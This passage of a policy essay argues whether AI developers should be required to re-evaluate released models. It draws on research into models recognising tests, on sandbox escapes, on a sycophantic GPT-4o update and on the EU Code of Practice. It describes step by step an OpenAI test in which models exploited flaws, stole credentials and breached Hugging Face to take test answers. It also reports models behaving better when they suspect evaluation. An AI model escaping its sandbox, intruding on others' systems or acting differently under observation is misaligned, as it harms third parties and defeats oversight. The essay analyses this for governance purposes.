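*Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used the first approach. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), nine models tried to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The score was the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

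Li and colleagues then built a newer version with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They chose the questions separately for each model because wording that worked well for one could work badly for another. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the transcripts and questions changed. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

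A model may recognise a test when asked but not consider the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on unprompted awareness, assuming that models answer honestly, and treat what models volunteer as a lower bound. In Apollo Research's 2025 tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned that it might be being tested in up to a third of runs. Models that did not reason before answering mentioned this less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of the possibility.

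In system cards, Claude models' recorded awareness of being tested has risen unevenly. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such awareness in about 13% of cases in an automated audit, much more than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness significantly more than previous models. In September, Mythos 5.1 was in line with earlier models. In November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

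Those November models also did very well on a test of tendency. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The last drop is far too large to be chance. Better training could explain it, but so could the model suspecting more often that it is being tested, and it is impossible to tell which from the percentages alone. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers real-world behaviour harder to predict because of this suspicion.

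Critics raised the same objection to Astra's 0%. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, describes a trap in which OpenAI hid a second answer in the software around some very hard intrusion problems. Astra never tried to take the hidden answer, but in half of the runs it reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it. The post treats this as a sign that Astra recognised the test. That seems plausible, although thinking about grades does not prove that a model would have behaved worse otherwise.

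The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour comes from changing that awareness inside the model. Transformer describes how Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns in Sonnet 4.5 that represented ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and suppressed them while the model worked. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as previous Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good results. It is therefore sensible to give a clean result less weight rather than ignore it.

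Suppose Tern recognises 80% of trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only 6,000 of 30,000 clean trials then count as evidence, and the upper limit on the rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. The testers would need 150,000 clean trials to get back to the original limit. If Tern recognises every trial that offers a real chance to do harm, no number of trials is enough to set a limit.

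Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. Anthropic found signs of this in Mythos 5.1, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In some transcripts, the model seemed to regard its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action. Most of these transcripts came from an early version, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they are evidence that this happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

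### What testers do about it

The obvious response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic starts some audit sessions from real internal work and puts copies of its own code on the test computers. It does this sparingly, partly because one model's transcript can look odd to another model.

A re-evaluation has an advantage here over a pre-release test because the model already has real users. Its developer can take a real conversation, remove the last answer and have the model write it again, so everything the model reads comes from actual use. Li and colleagues tried a version of this with other models' conversations. Even after the new model had rewritten the last nine messages, its judgement depended on which company's model had held the original conversation. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which a developer has plenty of after release, if its privacy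 promises allow their use.

They also recommend publishing, alongside each test's results, a measure of how easily models recognise it as a test. On a subset of well-known benchmarks, the three newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the transcript a test for more than 83% of questions on average. A regulator should give a clean result from a test that models easily recognise less weight than the same result from one they often mistake for real work.

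Testers can also look inside the model for unstated awareness that it is being tested. In one simulated conversation with a user who had become emotionally dependent on it, an early version of Mythos 5.1 behaved well and nobody mentioned a test, but Anthropic's translation tool described the model's internal state as treating the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Such tools are new and can be wrong. They are most useful for casting doubt on a particular clean result, and finding nothing does not show that the model was unaware.

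### Who should run the test

The developer can start fastest and has the best access, including to the unfiltered model, its internal activity and the records of real use. But it also loses money if the test goes badly. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of the September models itself and used an earlier Claude model, Mythos 5, as the judge in its main audit. Carro and colleagues advise against using judges from the same family, because a model may favour output like its own. Anthropic checked for this and found that Mythos 5.1 had a clear bias as a judge, but it was only 0.1 points on a 10-point scale. The commercial bias of the people who choose the tests and interpret the scores is probably a bigger problem.

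A hired evaluator has less reason than the developer to want the model to pass, but it still depends on the developer for its fee, its access, or both. Outside testers do find problems. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach, though Anthropic rated this as low severity. But thezvi reads METR's report on Mythos 5.2 as a sign that METR could not run many tests and had to rely partly on what the company told it. An evaluator in that position can check a developer's reasoning but cannot really replicate the result.

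AISI, METR and another outside tester, Frontier Design, tested the 5.2 models before release. A state institute such as AISI does not depend on the developer for business, but it still needs the developer's cooperation unless the law gives it a right to access. What it needs from the developer depends on the question it is trying to answer.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Can an ordinary customer get harmful help from the model? | A customer account |
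| What can the model do without its filters? | An unfiltered version and a large token budget |
| Does it behave well only because it recognises the test? | Its reasoning and internal activity |
| How often does the problem happen in real use? | Records of real use |

Most outsiders can get only the first kind of access to a commercial model. The second kind would be enough for Tern. The institute could run the outside group's software on an unfiltered copy kept on the developer's computers to protect the model from theft. The developer would also have to hand over its March set-up for the control and promise not to change the model during the test.

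Computing costs would rarely be a good reason to refuse a second evaluation. One run of Humanity's Last Exam on Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,200, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, and 300 long trials of Tern would cost about $3,000. Staff time to build realistic practice networks and read the transcripts would probably cost more. The exception is testing for a rare tendency with no known cause, because 30,000 long trials would cost $300,000 and the model might recognise most of them as tests.

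## Whether re-evaluation should be compulsory

Developers already retest released models when they choose to. The argument for compelling them has four steps:

1. Evidence that arrives after release can overturn a safety justification.
2. The developer usually sees that evidence first.
3. The developer pays for the test and for acting on a bad result, but bears only part of the harm if the model is dangerous.
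4. Developers left to themselves will therefore retest too rarely.

Events since April 2025 support some of these steps better than others.

### Evidence that weakened a justification

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a personal blog, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. It also raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". One of its reasons for considering the models safe had failed, but Anthropic did not change its overall conclusion.

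Evidence of a problem sometimes exists long before anyone looks for it. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, Anthropic said it had found evidence of its own models doing the same, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic probably had the relevant records already, and OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to search them.

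### Who sees the evidence first

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with bad ideas. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. OpenAI later wrote that its automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

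The company's safety policy would not have required a new test either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated ten days before the GPT-4o release, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI had just moved persuasion out of it because the framework is reserved for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o within days anyway. Millions of people could see the fault, and the company had an earlier version ready to restore.

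Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 breach, detected an AI agent in its systems, contained it and disclosed the incident about a week before OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had been running on OpenAI's models. OpenAI says its own security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact.

So the developer often isn't the first to notice a problem, but it usually holds the records needed to work out what happened. Hugging Face could see an intruder, but only OpenAI could establish which models were involved, what instructions they had, and which safeguards were switched off. This supports compulsory re-evaluation at least as well as the original claim does, because an outsider with good evidence may still need the developer's help to finish the investigation.

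### What the word "deployed" leaves out

The breach began in the ExploitGym evaluation, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks and left out the filters that customers' versions have, to measure their full ability.

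The test environment had no direct internet access and could only fetch software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, they got into its servers and took the solutions from its production database. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

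Nobody outside OpenAI could use the prototype, so a rule limited to deployed models would not have covered it before or after the breach. A bill that members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure has the same gap, since it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents in structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

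The breach was nevertheless strong evidence about Sol. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the breach showed what current models can do, particularly without their usual safeguards. OpenAI similarly wrote that abilities seen in AISI's tests do apply in real-world settings. This evidence would be reasonable grounds to retest a released version of Sol, and OpenAI did write a new test and run it on Sol.

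A rule for unreleased models could cover any that the developer runs with a possible route to other people's computers. The prototype had such a route, although OpenAI didn't know it. But this rule would also cover much ordinary research, so the duty would have to be lighter, perhaps prompt reporting and a review of the containment.

### Who pays

Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, stop it and reconstruct what had happened, although it had no part in the test. That fits the claim that developers bear only some of the harm they cause. But OpenAI also suffered substantial setbacks. It deactivated the prototype and accepted slower research while it tightened its controls. According to Free Press Journal, it also paused training for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. These pauses were partly a response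 to the cyber abilities of its next model, Astra, so only some of the delay was due to the breach.

Publicity made the breach expensive for OpenAI. If a criminal used Tern to break into a hospital's computers and nobody traced the attack to Tern, its developer would pay nothing. The gap between the developer's losses and everyone else's is therefore widest when harm is hard to trace, as it often is with computer intrusion.

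The companies acknowledge that competition adds to the problem. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic no longer promises to meet its full safety recommendations regardless of what rivals do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it will not meaningfully raise overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

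A duty that binds every developer would reduce this disadvantage. Anthropic concludes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. A national law would still not cover developers abroad, so Anthropic also wants countries to align their rules.

### What the companies promise

Companies' published policies show what they will commit to voluntarily. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months covering all of its publicly deployed models, with test results and mitigations for each. Between reports, it will publish an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. It does not promise an extra analysis when new evidence emerges about an old model. If Anthropic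 had made Tern, it could wait to address the September report until its next risk report, up to six months later, and the policy doesn't say that the test results in that risk report must be new.

Some of Anthropic's other plans are weaker still. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company calls the goals in its safety roadmap "no hard commitments", although the company says missing them would reflect poorly on it.

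OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires testing when a change to a released model could take it past a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. The change might be a major new feature, permission for customers to train the model further, or an update that makes it unexpectedly more capable. For an unchanged model, OpenAI says only that it follows new elicitation methods, reassesses its evaluations "as needed", and will review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

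OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, goes further. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, if OpenAI has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its reasons for accepting a model's risks have been "materially undermined", it will carry out a new risk assessment and update its report on the model as appropriate. The framework's examples are further training, riskier uses of the model, and a serious incident.

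That standard is demanding because OpenAI requires "grounds to believe" rather than "grounds to suspect", and the evidence must also show that the damage to the justification is material. OpenAI sets a lower standard for its light-touch evaluations, which need only a reason to believe that a model's risks "may have materially changed". The September report on Tern would easily meet this lower standard, but OpenAI says only that it "may" run these evaluations.

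OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice. Tern's developer could argue that the first exception applies, since the outside group changed only the software around the model. OpenAI would have some difficulty making that argument about its own models, because the same document treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

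Google DeepMind's promise is looser. Its safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. The criterion closest to re-evaluation is 3.2.4.2, "Mechanism to incorporate novel risks post-deployment". Meta scored 75% on it and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each scored 10%, and the other six (Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere) scored zero.

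The table adds four related criteria.

| What the framework should contain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Highest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way to act on novel risks found after deployment | 10% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| A process for finding novel risks after deployment | 0% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| A set frequency of evaluation | 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Monitoring of outside changes that raise risk | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
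| Allowance for later gains from training and tools | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Meta scored 75% because it committed to designing new tests for newly identified threats and allowed for entirely new kinds of risk. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so it could miss a model that makes one difficult step much easier.

These scores are only rough evidence about retesting. They measure companies' written policies rather than their practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. The Anthropic passages they quote seem to predate the company's February 2026 policy rewrite. Tern's problem is new evidence about a known risk, so a company with no procedure for novel risks might still handle it well. The low scores on monitoring outside changes, including zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI, are more worrying for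 a case like Tern's because that criterion covers the falling cost of getting dangerous work out of a model.

### An understated risk report

A model crosses the research-speed threshold in Anthropic's policy if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

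METR had already criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February. In May it published two versions of its review (METR, 2026), one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. It also cited its own findings on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used.

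In November, METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. Using internal data from Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, but said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Under Anthropic's policy, once a model crosses the threshold, the company must get an outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out important information.

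METR's finding concerns the pace of a company's research, so it is only indirect evidence about retesting a model. But it shows that a developer trying to describe its own risks can underestimate them, and that outsiders may need internal data to correct the error. Anthropic provided that data voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide could have refused.

Some evidence also counts against the prediction that developers will do too little. thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a lot of new information in its August report, some of it alarming. He had expected at least as many mistakes but had not expected the company to admit them all, though he adds that this assumes it left out nothing worse. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update without being ordered to, paused valuable training and tested an older model for the behaviour seen in the breach.

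Most of these examples involve public failures or unusually open companies. If a developer receives a worrying report, decides not to retest the model and nobody is visibly harmed, the decision leaves no public trace, so the known cases probably make voluntary retesting look better than it is. The case for compulsion is strongest when the evidence draws little public attention and the developer is reluctant to act. It is weak for a scandal like the one over the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI started removing after three days, because a formal re-evaluation would probably have taken longer.

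### Cost, delay and false alarms

Developers could reasonably object that safety work is already expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. But that monitoring runs continuously, and a targeted test like the one for Tern is far cheaper.

A better objection is that an urgent re-evaluation could postpone the next release or rush its testing, because the people who can test Tern are probably busy testing its successor. A rule can limit this disruption by confining the new test to the disputed part of the safety justification. The developer can usually keep selling Tern in the meantime.

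Rivals could exploit the rule by sending in a stream of alarming reports, but a cheap first check would remove most of the benefit to them. For example, if a developer gets 100 reports a year, of which five are right, and a full re-evaluation costs $200,000 including staff, testing every report would cost $20 million a year. The developer could instead start by spending $5,000 on trying to reproduce each result. If this check let through 90% of the correct reports and 10% of the others, the developer would run 14 full re-evaluations a year on average, and the total cost would fall to $3.3 million. It would also miss about one real problem every two years.

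The check works only if whoever reports the problem supplies the method, the settings and the transcripts, so a rule should require all three. The rule should not exclude rivals altogether, because they have the skill and computing power to find real problems. Anthropic's discovery after the Hugging Face disclosure suggests that one company's findings can be useful to another.

### Doubts that nobody writes down

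An employee at Tern's developer might suspect in May that the March token budget was too small. If a written doubt can trigger an expensive test, a cautious lawyer may advise staff to raise doubts only in conversation. The company would then have fewer records and probably make worse decisions, and regulators would have less to find after an accident. This resembles wilful ignorance, except that the company knows about the problem and avoids recording it.

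Protecting staff who raise concerns helps. Under its policy, Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it is breaking its own rules, promises to protect the people who make them, and updates the board quarterly. It also shares the unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so a doubtful claim is harder to keep within a small group. But the reporting channel covers breaches of the policy, and the employee worried about Tern's token budget may not be alleging one.

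A rule could also make it routine for developers to write down their doubts. OpenAI says it records, along with its justification for each model, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Tern's developer could have written in March that its conclusion depended on a modest token budget and ordinary agent software. The September report would then have met a condition the company had set, and nobody could have blamed the employee for raising it. A developer that wants to avoid tests will write vague conditions, so someone outside the company has to read them at release.

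A law could also state that a doubt the company recorded and promptly investigated is not by itself proof of fault. None of this fully answers the objection, because staff will still know which emails are unwelcome.

### Too few evaluators, and developers too small to pay

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and, with the research group Redwood Research, agreed to assess the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach. The same few names recur because few organisations can do this work. Anthropic writes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for outside review of its risk reports, and calls its own efforts an experiment. It also rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company and those whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. These conditions are sensible, but they reduce the number of eligible reviewers.

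Compulsory re-evaluation would increase demand for outside testers before supply could catch up. The practical answer is to let the developer run most re-evaluations itself, with an outside tester approving the design beforehand and checking the logs afterwards. This takes far less of the tester's time than a full independent test, which a regulator could reserve for the most serious cases. The compromise is weakest when the developer has a strong reason to want the model to pass.

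A compulsory test that is a trivial expense for OpenAI could be a large one for a start-up. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. The bill that followed the Hugging Face breach applies only to systems that cost over $100 million to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill covers it only if it also earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

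Training cost and revenue are easy to measure but only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. For far less than $100 million, a small company can take a powerful model that someone else has published and train it further on hacking exercises. Smaller companies may also have weaker safeguards. The start-ups Magic and Cohere scored 11% and 8% overall in the study by Stelling and colleagues, compared with 33% for OpenAI.

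Exempting small companies from paying for re-evaluation would be better than exempting them from re-evaluation itself. They would have to provide the model and its records, and a public institute would run the test. This would also reduce the risk that large firms benefit from rules that only they can afford.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. If the developer had published Tern's weights in March, people could have made thousands of copies by September. Re-evaluation might then seem pointless, because the developer could not withdraw those copies or add filters to them.

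Re-evaluating a model with published weights is less useful, but it can still be worthwhile. The developer can warn likely targets, ask the main download sites to remove the model and hold back a more capable successor. Suppose these measures cost 10 and prevent only a tenth of the harm, and the other figures are the same as in the earlier example with the 70% test. Testing is then better than doing nothing if the chance that Tern is dangerous is above 4.7%, and better than acting without a test if that chance is below 19.4%. When the developer could withdraw the model, the first threshold was 1.0%. A rule should therefore require somewhat stronger evidence for a model with published weights.

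Developers should do most of the evaluation before they release a model's weights, while they can still decide not to. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing the weights of an existing model is a change that can require new tests, which should include further training of the kind an attacker could do.

### Fixed dates, liability and auditors inside the company

Testing every released model on fixed dates would avoid several of these problems, because nobody would have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, rivals would gain nothing from false alarms, and staff would have no reason to keep quiet. Microsoft's framework already commits it to re-evaluating models at least every six months, and Naver's commits it to doing so every three months or when performance increases sixfold, according to Stelling and colleagues.

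With a test every six months, though, evidence that arrives at random comes three months before the next test on average. If Tern's scheduled test was the week before the September report, the next would be in March and might use the same weak set-up. Fixed dates work better as a backstop for catching models that no outsider has examined.

Liability would make the developer pay victims for the harm its model causes. A developer that expected to pay for all of the harm would want to test whenever testing was best for society, and no regulator would have to assess the evidence.

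It is hard to make a developer pay for all of the harm its model causes. Victims of an intrusion often cannot find out which model the intruder used, or whether the intruder needed one. The harms that OpenAI defines as severe, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, could exceed what a developer can pay, and a company has little reason to worry about damages beyond its total assets. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and fear of them gives developers another reason not to write down their doubts. Liability could still support a testing rule if courts treated an unexplained failure to retest, when there was good evidence for doing so, as a sign of negligence.

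A third option is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI backs a bill in Congress that would do this, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Resident evaluators could see internal test results as they arrive and hear doubts that staff don't put in emails. METR's work with Anthropic's data suggests that such access is valuable.

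But people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share its outlook, especially if the company pays them. A paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns of this risk. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote it and formerly led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior without other tools to back them up. An evaluator inside Tern's developer could read the March logs in September and see that the token budget had been too small. But the evaluator could only recommend running the test again unless a rule required the company to do so.

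## Duties that already fall on developers

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most detailed rule on what a developer must do when evidence against a released model appears. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. *Safety & Security Chapter*, on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, reproduces the part for models with "systemic risk". These are risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The drafters assumed only about five to 15 companies would have to follow this chapter.

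### From a listed condition to a recall

The Code's process starts at release, when the developer sends a report under Measure 7.2 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Measure 3.5 then requires the developer to monitor the model. Suggested methods in the Code include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, watching public forums and software repositories, and supporting outside research. The developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and normally may not delay their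 publications by more than 30 business days. This access would let outsiders run the kind of unfiltered test that Tern needs.

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment whenever this condition is met, and a full assessment includes evaluations of the model. The Code therefore requires developers to re-evaluate an unchanged model when new evidence is strong enough.

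The duty to reassess is firmer than the duty to run new tests, because the developer doesn't have to repeat parts of its earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The drafters wanted the effort to be proportionate to the risk. Tern's developer could keep its March results on biology, which the September report does not affect, but could hardly keep its results on intrusion. If the only new fact was that customers had started using Tern for payments, the developer might argue that its old tests were still appropriate and only its estimate of the harm needed revising.

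The Code also sets a standard for any new tests. Testers must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the attackers they are worried about, and must give the model at least the tools it will probably have in use. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. Repeating Tern's March evaluation with the March software would not meet this standard.

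If the developer finds the risks unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add mitigations, and reassess the risks before continuing.

### Five examples of grounds

The Code gives five examples of reasonable grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the developer listed at release has come true.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what its set-up allows it to do) have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, more tools or more computing power at run time.
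3. People's use of the model, or the products that contain it, have changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New developments materially weaken the link between the old tests and the real world, materially improve testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

The fourth example is surprisingly broad, because it covers near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and similar models, which can belong to another company. A separate measure, on when developers must review their general safety frameworks, counts incidents only if they are likely to indicate unacceptable risk, but Measure 7.6 does not have this limit. Read literally, it would mean that the Hugging Face breach was grounds for OpenAI to reassess GPT-5.6 Sol, and for rivals to reassess any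 model they believed to be about as capable. The AI Office might not insist on that reading, since the incident must still be relevant to the developer's justification.

Weaker evidence can also lead to some testing. Developers must run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they define in their frameworks, for instance when a model gets more computing power or new users. If the results are worrying, they must widen the assessment or carry out a full one. These lighter evaluations resemble a light first check on outside reports, except that the developer chooses the trigger points and may not include outside reports among them.

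### Deadlines

| Event | Deadline for the developer |
|---|---|
| New evidence about an unchanged model | Update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it |
| The developer deliberately changes the model | Finish the assessment and update before releasing the change |
| No new event, for the company's most capable models | Update at least every six months |
| The company approves an updated report | Give the AI Office access within five business days |

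One of the three exceptions to the six-monthly update applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report. The Code's examples of change include more tools and more computing power at run time, so Tern's developer could hardly rely on this exception after the September report. OpenAI's version is more lenient because it requires an update only if the change is material.

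Another exception applies if the company will release a more capable model within a month. This saves work, but customers may keep using the old model long after the new one arrives. If the old model is then no longer among the company's most capable, the six-monthly duty ends and only new evidence can require another assessment.

The last exception covers a model that is about as safe as a "safe reference model", or safer, for every risk the developer has identified. The developer must show, among other things, that the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant tests, apart from minor differences. Any model released before the Code was published can be a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

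A report about one model can therefore affect several others. Suppose Tern's developer sells two smaller models and has justified both by comparing them with Tern. If Tern loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference for the smaller models or give them the full assessment it had avoided.

The Code sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, unlike its open-ended deadline for new evidence. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Testing takes longer than reporting, and the time it takes varies more, so a single deadline for every re-evaluation would be unwise. But the drafters could have set a short deadline for deciding whether the evidence amounts to reasonable grounds, which takes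 much less work than testing.

### What would happen to Tern

The September report fits the fifth example best, because it suggests the March tests were a poor guide to what Tern can do in practice. It probably fits the second as well, and it fits the first if the developer listed better agent software as a condition in March.

Suppose the developer takes five business days to decide that it has grounds, then spends 20 business days on the evaluation, which the Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. If writing and approving the update takes another five, and the developer uses all five days it has to share the result, the AI Office receives the update seven weeks after the outside group published its report. If the developer first has to advertise for an outside evaluator for 20 business days, the total is 11 weeks. The Code fixes only the last of these periods, the five days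 for sharing the result. That period starts when the developer approves the update under its own procedures, so a slow internal approval also pushes back the deadline for sharing it.

The Code doesn't explicitly require the developer to stop selling Tern in the meantime. But Measure 4.2 also applies when the developer can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. If its engineers reproduce the break-ins on the third day, the developer should restrict Tern's intrusion features then, without waiting for the full results.

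If the new tests confirm the report, the developer decides which restrictions are necessary. An ambiguous result should count somewhat against the model, because the Code requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later gains in capability.

### A voluntary code and a binding law

Developers choose whether to sign the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate the risks, and that the Code is guidance on how to comply. The main binding provision, Article 55, requires these developers to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

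If Tern's developer had not signed the Code, it would still have to comply with Article 55 and show the Commission some other adequate way of doing so. It could argue that its own method was good enough without a list of failure conditions or a five-day deadline. Signing would not guarantee compliance either, since the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025, unofficial online edition) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

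The Code is therefore stronger than a company's voluntary policy but weaker than a statute. A signatory that ignored Measure 7.6 would lose its easiest way to show that it complies with Article 55, and the Commission has its own powers to investigate.

### The developer judges its own case

The developer is the first to decide whether it has reasonable grounds for concern. Even if the test is objective, someone else has to notice a wrong decision and challenge it.

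The AI Office is fairly well placed to do that. It normally receives the developer's full, unredacted list of failure conditions, so it could compare the September report with what the developer wrote in March. It can also ask for records of the key decisions in the developer's risk assessment, which should include a decision that the report gave no grounds for an update. But the developer doesn't have to provide those records unless asked.

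In July 2025, the drafters doubted that the AI Office had enough people to do this. Their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, recommends expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and complains that it is "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. Unless the office's staff read the research on agent software, they won't ask Tern's developer about it. The office may have grown since July 2025.

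Outside researchers know even less, because the Code requires developers to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary has to describe the results and mitigations at a high level, but it can leave out the failure conditions. The group that tested Tern might not know that it had found one of them. Publishing the conditions, except for details that would help attackers, would let outsiders aim their tests at the assumptions that matter most.

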